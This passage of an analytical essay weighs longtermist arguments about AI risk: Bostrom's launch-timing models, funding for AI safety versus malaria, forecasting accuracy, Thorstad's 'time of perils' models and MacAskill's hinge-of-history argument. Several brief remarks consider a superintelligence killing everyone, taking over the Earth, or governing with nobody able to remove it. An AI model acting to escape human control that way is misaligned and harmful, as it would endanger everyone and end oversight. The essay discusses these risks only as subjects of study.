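Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*), so eight million lives equal about thirteen years of malaria deaths. If nets save a life for $5,000, saving that many people with nets would cost $40 billion, assuming charities could work at that scale. The programme is the better buy if it costs less than that. But the average living person has about 40 years left, whereas a small child saved from malaria may have 60, so if years of life matter rather than the number of lives, the programme has to cost less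 than about $27 billion.

However, nobody can measure a change of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of extinction, whereas researchers have tested malaria nets in randomised trials. The comparison also depends heavily on the assumed cost of reducing the risk. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would lower it by one in 100,000. That would save an expected 80,000 people alive now at $12,500 each, which is more than it costs to save a life with nets. At Shulman and Thornley's price, each life would cost $50,000. A government that routinely spends millions to prevent one death should fund AI safety at either price. A donor choosing between AI safety and nets has a closer decision, and may need to count future people to prefer AI safety.

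### Why counting only the living can favour speed

Giving more weight to the living can make people less cautious about AI, as Bostrom (2026) shows in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He sets future generations aside and asks which launch date would be best for people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, so waiting isn't safe either. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

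His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that it kills everybody instead, launching increases life expectancy whenever

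(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Most of this comes from the promise of lasting youth. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

People could also wait for the risk to fall. In Bostrom's next model, safety research steadily reduces the danger while people go on dying at the usual rate, and the best delay in years is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)].

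Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is negative, the best time to launch is now. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is immediately for an initial risk of 5%, after about eight months for 20%, and after about nine years for 50%.

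Bostrom's reasoning in "Astronomical Waste" implied that lowering the risk by one percentage point could justify waiting ten million years, since the galaxies would still be there afterwards. For people alive now, who would all be dead by then, one percentage point justifies waiting about five months, because roughly one in forty of them would lose the chance to benefit with each year of delay. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) had reached a similar result, that people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should.

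Bostrom then adds that an aversion to gambling with one's life favours longer delays, while giving priority to the worst off favours shorter ones, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then perhaps pause for months or a few years while researchers test the real system. He adds that the models alone don't support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could do harm.

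The 97% figure shows the problem with judging the matter by average life expectancy. A plan certain to kill 97 people in every hundred and give the other three 1,400 years each would also slightly raise the average, but almost nobody would call it good for people alive now. Superintelligence also differs from surgery because a patient consents to surgery, whereas a few companies would be taking this gamble for everyone. And people want more than long lives for themselves. Many want their grandchildren to grow up, though Bostrom thinks this may roughly cancel out because young people also want their grandparents to survive.

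In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. A reply in the paper's online discussion, apparently by Bostrom, says that he wouldn't, all things considered, endorse counting only people alive now, but that this view might be one caucus in a moral parliament. A parliament that also had delegates for future people would wait longer. A longtermist may therefore protect living people here from a gamble that a theory concerned only with them would recommend.

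### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder connected with effective altruism. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The AI and biosecurity figures below come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and the 2025 health figure comes from its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

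| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $65 million | Over $150 million part-way through the year |
| Global health and wellbeing | Over $400 million | $1 billion committed to GiveWell's recommendations, besides other grants |

The two sides therefore received about the same amount in 2025, and perhaps $200 million is not counted under either in these figures. But "wellbeing" includes better conditions for farm animals and campaigns for more housing in California, so the world's poor received less than $400 million.

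It is hard to argue that the donors behind Coefficient Giving neglect people alive now. GiveWell, which looks for charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, was originally due to receive $175 million from it for 2026. In July the commitment rose to $1 billion. By the end of November Coefficient Giving had made $373.4 million of these grants, and it promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, as Reid reports. More than half of the new money is for malaria.

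The increase may not last, though. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes it as a one-off surge. Good Ventures is spending early because it expects other donors to bring much more money later, and Berger thinks the AI boom will produce some of them. There is already one small link between AI money and malaria. Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), any shares it receives will go to the foundation to pay for nets. Coefficient Giving is doing this mainly to keep its AI policy work independent of those companies, and nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

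Spending on AI safety still uses money that could save lives now. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that more than four million young children die each year in poorer countries, mostly from preventable causes, and that there are more good programmes than money to fund them. At $5,000 per life, a billion dollars spent on AI safety could instead have saved 200,000 people. A supporter can answer that the same billion would save as many living people, on average, if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in 40,000, but neither side can show whether it does.

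It is also misleading to describe this money as spending on future people. Coefficient Giving is hurrying because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, when most people now alive would still be here to suffer the consequences. The accusation of neglect should also be judged against what other donors do. Only about 6% of American charitable giving goes to international causes, so a donor who divides a fortune between AI safety and malaria is unusually generous to poor people abroad.

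The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, exists to reduce global catastrophic risks and put 86% of its 2025 money into AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). *Historical EA funding data* (2025), which covers effective altruism as a whole, at first suggested that AI and other longtermist work was drawing money away from global health, but its compiler later added data that changed some of the conclusions. Global health grants fell by 9% between 2022 and 2024 and longtermist grants fell by 13%, so money doesn't appear to have moved from one to the other.

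Effective altruists surveyed in 2024 would on average give 37% of the movement's resources to near-term work for people, 35% to longtermist work and 24% to near-term work for animals. The most engaged would give about 39% to longtermist work and about 30% to near-term work for people, while the less engaged would give 30% and 46%. Spending more time in the movement may lead people to rank the present lower, but it could equally be that people who already care about the far future get more involved. Even the most engaged group was far from using near-term benefits only to choose between options that are equally good for the far future.

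### Where the attention goes

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) discusses it alongside a *Washington Post* article quoting critics who thought claims about existential risk sounded closer to religion than research. Others reply that concern about existential risk can coexist with concern about present risks, as *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn’t* explains.

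Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

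The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. In the second experiment alone, the same kind of headlines lowered ratings of how much immediate harms would matter, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants and where every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

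The experiments are good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make readers stop caring about biased software. They can't show what years of such headlines would do. Survey respondents can also rate every danger as serious, while a parliamentary committee has time to examine only some of them.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest that talk of extinction does little to attract attention. They report that it has not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

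AlgorithmWatch's complaint is mostly about policymakers and funders, whom these studies don't cover. Loi and colleagues argue that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable ask how to align it instead of which AI systems citizens want and who should control them. They think this suits AI companies, which can present themselves as responsible by funding research on distant dangers while avoiding accountability for present ones. They point out that a fellowship programme funded by Open Philanthropy placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the US Senate's forums on AI in 2023.

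The fellowship shows that Open Philanthropy's money bought access. It is weaker evidence that present harms lost attention, because only one of the nine forums was about doomsday scenarios, while the others covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. The argument about companies' interests is also weaker than it was, because some people who fear extinction now want to stop AI development altogether, which would cost the companies far more than an audit for bias. Still, only a limited number of experts can advise a legislature, so the charge of distraction is more plausible there than among the public. A proper test would compare how much time legislators and regulators gave to present harms before and after extinction became a popular topic, allowing for the general growth of interest in AI.

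### Religious inheritance or impartial arithmetic

The neglect is clearest in the theory, where arithmetic is enough to explain it. Anyone who counts all people equally, expects there to be 10<sup>24</sup> of them and believes that present actions can affect them will give people alive now low priority, whatever their religious upbringing. Beckstead based his remark about rich countries on economic productivity, which has no particular connection with Christian eschatology. Christians have more often said that the poor have a special claim on us, as Leo XIV did when he asked for the benefits of AI to reach those who need them most.

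The same impartial arithmetic is why GiveWell exists. A donor who thinks a stranger in Congo matters as much as a neighbour will send money to Congo, where it saves more lives. If the donor also thinks that when people are born matters no more than where, the money may go to an AI laboratory instead. The numbers matter to people who reason like Greaves and MacAskill. On their own illustrative figures, leaving out future people is enough to put malaria nets ahead of AI safety. If religious hope were driving the choice, changing the numbers wouldn't make much difference.

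Religion could still partly explain why an empty universe strikes some people as a waste, but the surveys can't test this because they don't compare longtermists who were raised religious with those who weren't.

Tipler is a better example of religion leading to neglect, since his calm about machines exterminating people depended on his belief in resurrection. But belief in resurrection made Fedorov care more about particular people.

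## Do these visions make people too sure of how the future will go?

Tipler ignored the danger from machines because he was certain how the universe would end. Overconfidence is the other usual charge against people who connect AI with the destiny of the universe, and it is hard to test. Forecasters are overconfident if the things they call 90% likely happen much less than 90% of the time. Nobody can yet count how many predictions about the next million years come true, so critics usually look for features that are often found in Christian prophecies. They become suspicious when a prediction says that a great event is due soon, that one crisis will lead to lasting safety, or that history will arrive at a perfect state.

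### Dates within a lifetime

Many early Christians expected Christ to return while some of them were still alive. The technology writer Kevin Kelly suspected technologists of a similar habit. According to his "Maes–Garreau law", most hopeful predictions about a future technology fall within the forecaster's expected lifetime. If forecasters chose the last year they expected to be alive, a 40-year-old who expected to live to 80 would predict AI in about 40 years, and a 70-year-old with the same expectation would predict it in about ten.

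*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of past predictions to test the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that forecasters choose dates they would live to see. For 65 predictions, the predicted date could be compared with the forecaster's likely date of death, assuming that everyone lives to 80. The predictions did not support the law. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* puts the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI at −0.017, which is practically zero. Some other effect could be hiding the pattern, but there is no good evidence that forecasters were choosing dates this way.

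Armstrong and Sotala found that people most often predicted AI in 15 to 25 years, which a critic might say is close enough to excite an audience and far enough away to spare the forecaster embarrassment. Predicting the same wait year after year isn't always a sign of bias, though. Someone who thinks AI has a one in twenty chance of arriving each year will expect to wait about twenty years, and will still expect that a decade later if AI hasn't arrived and they have learned nothing new.

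The 2012 paper also wrongly reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, which suggested that the experts knew nothing useful. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. A better test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and pandemics, and others were "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions about world events. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the shorter-term questions were known. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall.

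Both groups, however, underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than either group had predicted on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters underestimated progress most. If AI enthusiasts were simply repeating an old religious mistake, the cautious forecasters should have done better. But forecasting a test score three years ahead is very different from forecasting extinction or utopia, so the result doesn't show that anyone's prediction of either is right.

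### The forecasts in late 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could happen as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was most of a decade away, but he changed his mind over about three months, partly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 the best models could barely solve problems from a high school competition, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

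Patel thinks AI research will go the same way. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better, which they can test by experiment. He also cites the evaluator METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November discussion that Patel hosted, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50% in the same discussion. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he doubts that better software can keep speeding up research for long if the supply of chips and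 real-world data stays roughly fixed. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

These numbers are startling, but they leave a lot of room for being wrong. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure is exactly 50% and Erdil's is 20%. If superhuman AI has not arrived by 2029, observers should shift the odds toward Erdil's view by a factor of 1.6 (80/50), and if it has, toward Kokotajlo's by a factor of 2.5 (50/20). Neither result would show that either man had been foolish, and observers would need many forecasts from each to learn who forecasts better.

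A forecaster who responds to evidence should also change their mind when the evidence changes, as Patel did. Kurzweil, by contrast, has kept his date of 2045 for two decades. But Patel's change of mind is not independent support for Kokotajlo's view, because Thomas Larsen, who helped Patel research and write the essay, had earlier co-written the scenario *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

### When a date passes

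Some critics expect AI believers to keep believing even if the predicted dates pass and nothing happens. The best-known support for this comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied the followers of Dorothy Martin, who predicted in 1954 that a flood would devastate the world and that flying saucers would rescue her group. According to the book, when neither came, the group believed more firmly and began to look for converts. The case became a standard example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with one another or with the facts.

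In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) re-examined the evidence and concluded the opposite, that Martin recanted, the group broke up, and its efforts to win converts stopped. Kelly drew on newspapers and magazines of the time, one of the psychologists' notes, and what later became of the believers, as The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* describes. Not everyone thinks this overturns the larger theory, which doesn't depend on a single case. But if Kelly is right, critics can no longer use the most famous case to predict how AI forecasters will behave.

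Other groups did survive a failed date. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return in October 1844. When he didn't, many of them gave up, but some decided that the date had marked an event in heaven, and the Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of that group. An AI forecaster could similarly claim in 2030 that superintelligence had arrived unnoticed. That claim is harder to make if the forecaster said beforehand what the AI would be able to do. Erdil, for example, expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

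### One dangerous period, then safety

Many longtermists believe that lasting safety will follow the present "time of perils", much as the millennium follows the tribulation in Hal Lindsey's account. The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined intelligent beings on many planets discovering enough science to destroy themselves, with some surviving and others perishing.

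The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much the longtermist argument depends on the safe period that follows. He starts with a simple model that Toby Ord had used, in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The chance of surviving the first *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*i*</sup>, so the expected value of the future is

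*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only 4*v*. In this model, humanity almost certainly won't last for billions of years, although in principle it could.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks alone. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If they survive, this century and everything after it are worth *v*/*r* on average. The gain is therefore

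*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

With *r* at 20% and *f* at 10%, the risk falls from 20% to 18% and the gain is 0.1*v*, a tenth of the value of one century. Eliminating this century's risk would gain only *v*. Because *r* cancels out, the same proportional cut is worth no more in a dangerous world than in a safe one. A higher risk gives people more to prevent, but it also makes it more likely that something else will kill everyone soon afterwards.

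A tenth of a century of human life is still an enormous amount of good. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) called the value in his version of the model "large, but not overwhelming". But a single donor might lower the risk by only a billionth, which would be worth a billionth of *v*. Helping people who are alive now could easily do more good.

The result is very different if the high risk is temporary. Suppose this century's risk is 20%, then falls to 0.01% per century forever. Surviving this century would then bring an expected 10,000 centuries' worth of value. Reducing this century's risk by two percentage points is therefore worth 0.02 × 10,000*v*, or 200*v*, which is two thousand times as much as before.

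The danger has to end soon as well. If it lasts *N* centuries and the risk afterwards is *r*<sub>*l*</sub>, the gain is

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> × *v*(1 − *r*<sub>*l*</sub>)/*r*<sub>*l*</sub>.

The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%. Thorstad's own figures start with a danger that lasts two centuries, and the top row applies his formula to one that lasts a single century.

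| Centuries of danger | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*v* | 20*v* | 200*v* |
| 2 | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
| 10 | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 20 | 0.1*v* | 0.4*v* | 3*v* |
| 50 | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad also checks whether the argument could work without a safe period. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would gain only five-ninths of *v*. If the value of a century grew with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain about 4.5*v*. If value grew with the cube, as it might if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed, the gain would be about 60*v*, but less if the expansion started late. All these gains become much larger if the risk is low to begin with. So longtermists who think both that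 the present risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable must nearly always assume that the danger will end.

That is a specific prediction about the next few centuries, and it does follow the pattern of tribulation followed by millennium. It could still be right, and the reasons for it have nothing to do with Revelation.

### Why the danger might end

In a 2019 talk about *The Precipice*, Ord argued that humanity cannot survive many centuries of risk at the present level. At his estimate of one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be about 16%. He concludes that the dangerous period will be short, because people will either reduce the risk or destroy themselves. This conclusion is sound, but it doesn't show which of the two will happen. It implies only that if people do survive for many centuries, they will probably be living in a safer world.

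Ord's case for the safe outcome relies on things people could do. *What is existential security* quotes an example from his book in which the risk starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%. Over all future centuries, the risks add up to about 10%, and the chance of surviving them all is a little over 90%. If the risk stayed at 1%, humanity would last about a hundred centuries on average. Ord thinks a steady fall may be easier than it sounds, since a good institution or a better understanding of the risks can protect many generations. The number of dangerous technologies left to discover may also be limited.

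Ord also expects humanity to become wiser, but Thorstad objects that Ord says little about how. Thorstad considers unity as one kind of wisdom. A country with 5% of the world's population has a reason to protect its own people, and a united world would have the same reason to protect everyone. Even if this made people care twenty times as much about preventing extinction, that twentyfold increase would be far smaller than the factor by which the argument needs risk to fall. Greater patience would help too, but voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

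Thorstad thinks an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, is one of the best reasons to expect the danger to end. As people get richer, another television or holiday adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose if everyone dies, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, if they allocate their resources in the best way, the risk may rise for a while and then fall toward zero.

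Thorstad objects that the risk in this model comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame technology. Carbon emissions rise when people buy more, but a better tool for designing viruses could be dangerous even if nobody bought anything else. Safety work can also create new dangers, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one toward it. And countries have little reason to allocate their resources in the best way, because each would prefer the others to pay to protect the world.

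Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but on Ord's estimates natural risks are a tiny part of the danger. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence able to take over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, because nothing travels faster than light. But no such colonies will exist for many millennia, so they can't end the danger soon.

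Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI will end the danger, which Bostrom discussed in *Superintelligence*. This is a large omission, because AI is now the most likely way for the risk to fall quickly. If Patel's forecast is right, within a decade there could be a machine that can detect every dangerous virus and settle disputes between countries. But the same machine might kill everyone, or govern badly with nobody able to remove it. Anyone who expects AI to make humanity permanently safe is hoping for something much like a saviour, and should have evidence strong enough to justify that hope.

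### How sure a longtermist has to be

A longtermist can answer Thorstad without being confident that the danger will end. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead's remark that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Yet a constant risk implies a very low chance. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* makes the point about a related model, in which the risk stays at one in 10,000 a year after the time of perils. The chance of surviving another million years is then about 10<sup>−43</sup>. Someone who assumes a constant risk may mean to be modest, but in effect rules out a long-lived civilization.

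The alternative is to spread one's belief over several possible futures. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, but gives a 1% chance that it will fall to one in a million after this century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about

0.99 × 0.1*v* + 0.01 × 20,000*v* ≈ 200*v*.

Someone who felt certain that the risk would fall to 0.01% would get the same figure. A longtermist can therefore expect humanity to fail and still think that lowering the risk is extremely valuable.

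This answers the charge of overconfidence but makes the argument depend on an unlikely future. Nearly all of the 200*v* comes from the 1% chance, and nobody can say why that chance should be 1% instead of 0.01%. The argument also faces the familiar objection that a tiny chance of a vast benefit shouldn't outweigh everything else.

### Is this the most influential time in history?

Derek Parfit, who influenced most longtermists, wrote that we live during the "hinge of history". He thought humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if people acted wisely in the next few centuries. Ord has said that the present danger gives our time "immense meaning", and that he hopes to tell his children we played "the part that history gave us". This sounds like a preacher telling a congregation that it is the chosen generation.

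William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, argues against the idea that this is the most influential century ever. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), he noted that many longtermists he knew would give this idea a more than 30% chance of being true. He found it striking that longtermists held this view, because a person can care most about the far future and still think that later generations will have better opportunities to affect it. If they will, a donor should perhaps invest the money and leave it to them. He developed the argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2022).

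MacAskill argues that if humanity lasts a million centuries and we know nothing else about them, the chance that ours is the most influential is one in a million. To raise that chance to one in two, we would need evidence about a million times more likely to appear if ours is the most influential century than if it isn't. He also points out that people now understand the world and how to change it much better than they used to. Someone who wanted to improve the far future in the year 1000 would hardly have known where to start. If understanding keeps improving, our descendants may think that we hardly knew where to start either.

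Defenders reply that we have evidence that this century is unusual. Economies have been growing very fast by historical standards, and this can't go on for long. Thorstad calculates that at 2.1% a year, average income would pass 10<sup>100</sup> dollars within 110 centuries, which is absurd. Fast growth must therefore occupy a small part of any very long history, and we live in that part. People who live early can also do things that later generations can't undo, such as driving the species extinct. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds important ambiguities in what MacAskill means by an influential time and criticises both of his arguments.

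The physicists who built the first atomic bomb could have used MacAskill's reasoning to conclude that their decade was probably ordinary. They would have been wrong, because the bomb itself was strong evidence that the decade was unusual. His argument works best as a warning that people need strong evidence to claim that their own time is unusual, and rapid progress in AI provides more of that evidence than there was when he made the argument.

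The answer matters much less in practice than the language suggests. A government deciding whether to test AI systems for dangerous abilities needs to know how dangerous they are, how much the tests would help and what they would cost. It can decide without knowing whether some time in the far future will matter even more than the present. The claim about the most influential time matters mainly to donors choosing between spending now and saving for later, and even they need only compare this century with later ones in which their money could still be spent.

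### A perfect state at the end

Moynihan's warning that people stretch sensible concepts until they meet religious needs applies especially well to safety. Wanting to lower the risk of extinction is sensible, but it is also easy to imagine that hardly anything else will be wrong once the risk is low, and gradually come to picture the safe world as heaven. Someone who stretched the concept of safety this way would be prone to what Hughes called the utopian error of overlooking the dangers on the way.

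Longtermists have their own reason to distrust a plan for a perfect society. A mistaken utopia could be as hard to escape as a permanent world tyranny. If people in 1800 had made their values permanent, many countries would still permit slavery. We probably hold some beliefs that our descendants will find equally shocking, and we can't tell which.

This is why Ord wants a "long reflection" before humanity chooses its future. MacAskill similarly proposes "viatopia" (from the Latin word for a road), a state of society that is on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He wants society to be safe from catastrophe, keep its options open and be able to recognise its mistakes, rather than aim for a particular destination as a utopian would.

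Viatopia is a good reply to the charge that longtermists think they know how history should end. It also partly answers Blumenberg's worry about final goals, because nobody in a viatopia could claim to know the goal. But it still assumes there is a goal, since MacAskill supposes that some futures are nearly as good as possible and that a society could be on the way to one. A critic who thinks there are many good ways to live, none better than the others, won't see why humanity needs to be on course for such a future.

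Keeping every option open is also difficult in practice, because a society would have to stop anyone from taking an irreversible step, such as sending out machines to settle the galaxy. Preventing this everywhere for centuries would take a powerful authority of the kind Thiel warns about. MacAskill could reply that a society in which one company can claim the galaxy has already given up most of its options. Both dangers are real, and calling the destination open doesn't show how to avoid either.

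### A future without a turning point

People can take advanced AI seriously and still reject all three of these patterns. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit how fast it transforms society. They criticise the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, which they call technological determinism. They say that many heads of AI companies hold this belief, as do some of the industry's fiercest opponents, who concentrate on slowing AI down because they too assume that nothing else could keep society safe.

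Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. A determinist may expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease in a few years. A sceptic may answer that new drugs need clinical trials, which take years however quickly a machine finds the drug. They agree with the sceptic about the trials but ask how to speed them up, for instance by doing more of the testing on computers. In their picture, no single date decides everything, and people would go on reforming hospitals, courts and regulators for decades. People would also need to be able to recover from accidents they failed to prevent.

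In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already contrasted this view with utopian and dystopian accounts, which they criticized for treating AI as though it were a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

A forecast without a climax can be overconfident too. Kapoor and colleagues predict that the bottlenecks will mostly remain, but people who expected AI itself to improve slowly have recently made poor predictions. Hospitals and governments are slow partly because people run them. If AI systems could found companies, direct robots and carry out research without waiting for human approval, they might get around many of the institutions expected to slow them down. An engineered virus could also quickly wipe out even a society that changes slowly.

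The two sides disagree about something researchers can measure. Patel thinks AI will soon automate AI research because so much of it consists of well-defined problems with checkable answers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on such problems and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. Patel's forecast will look much better if reviewers begin to accept the papers, and Erdil's later date will look much better if they keep rejecting them while scores on well-defined tasks keep rising.
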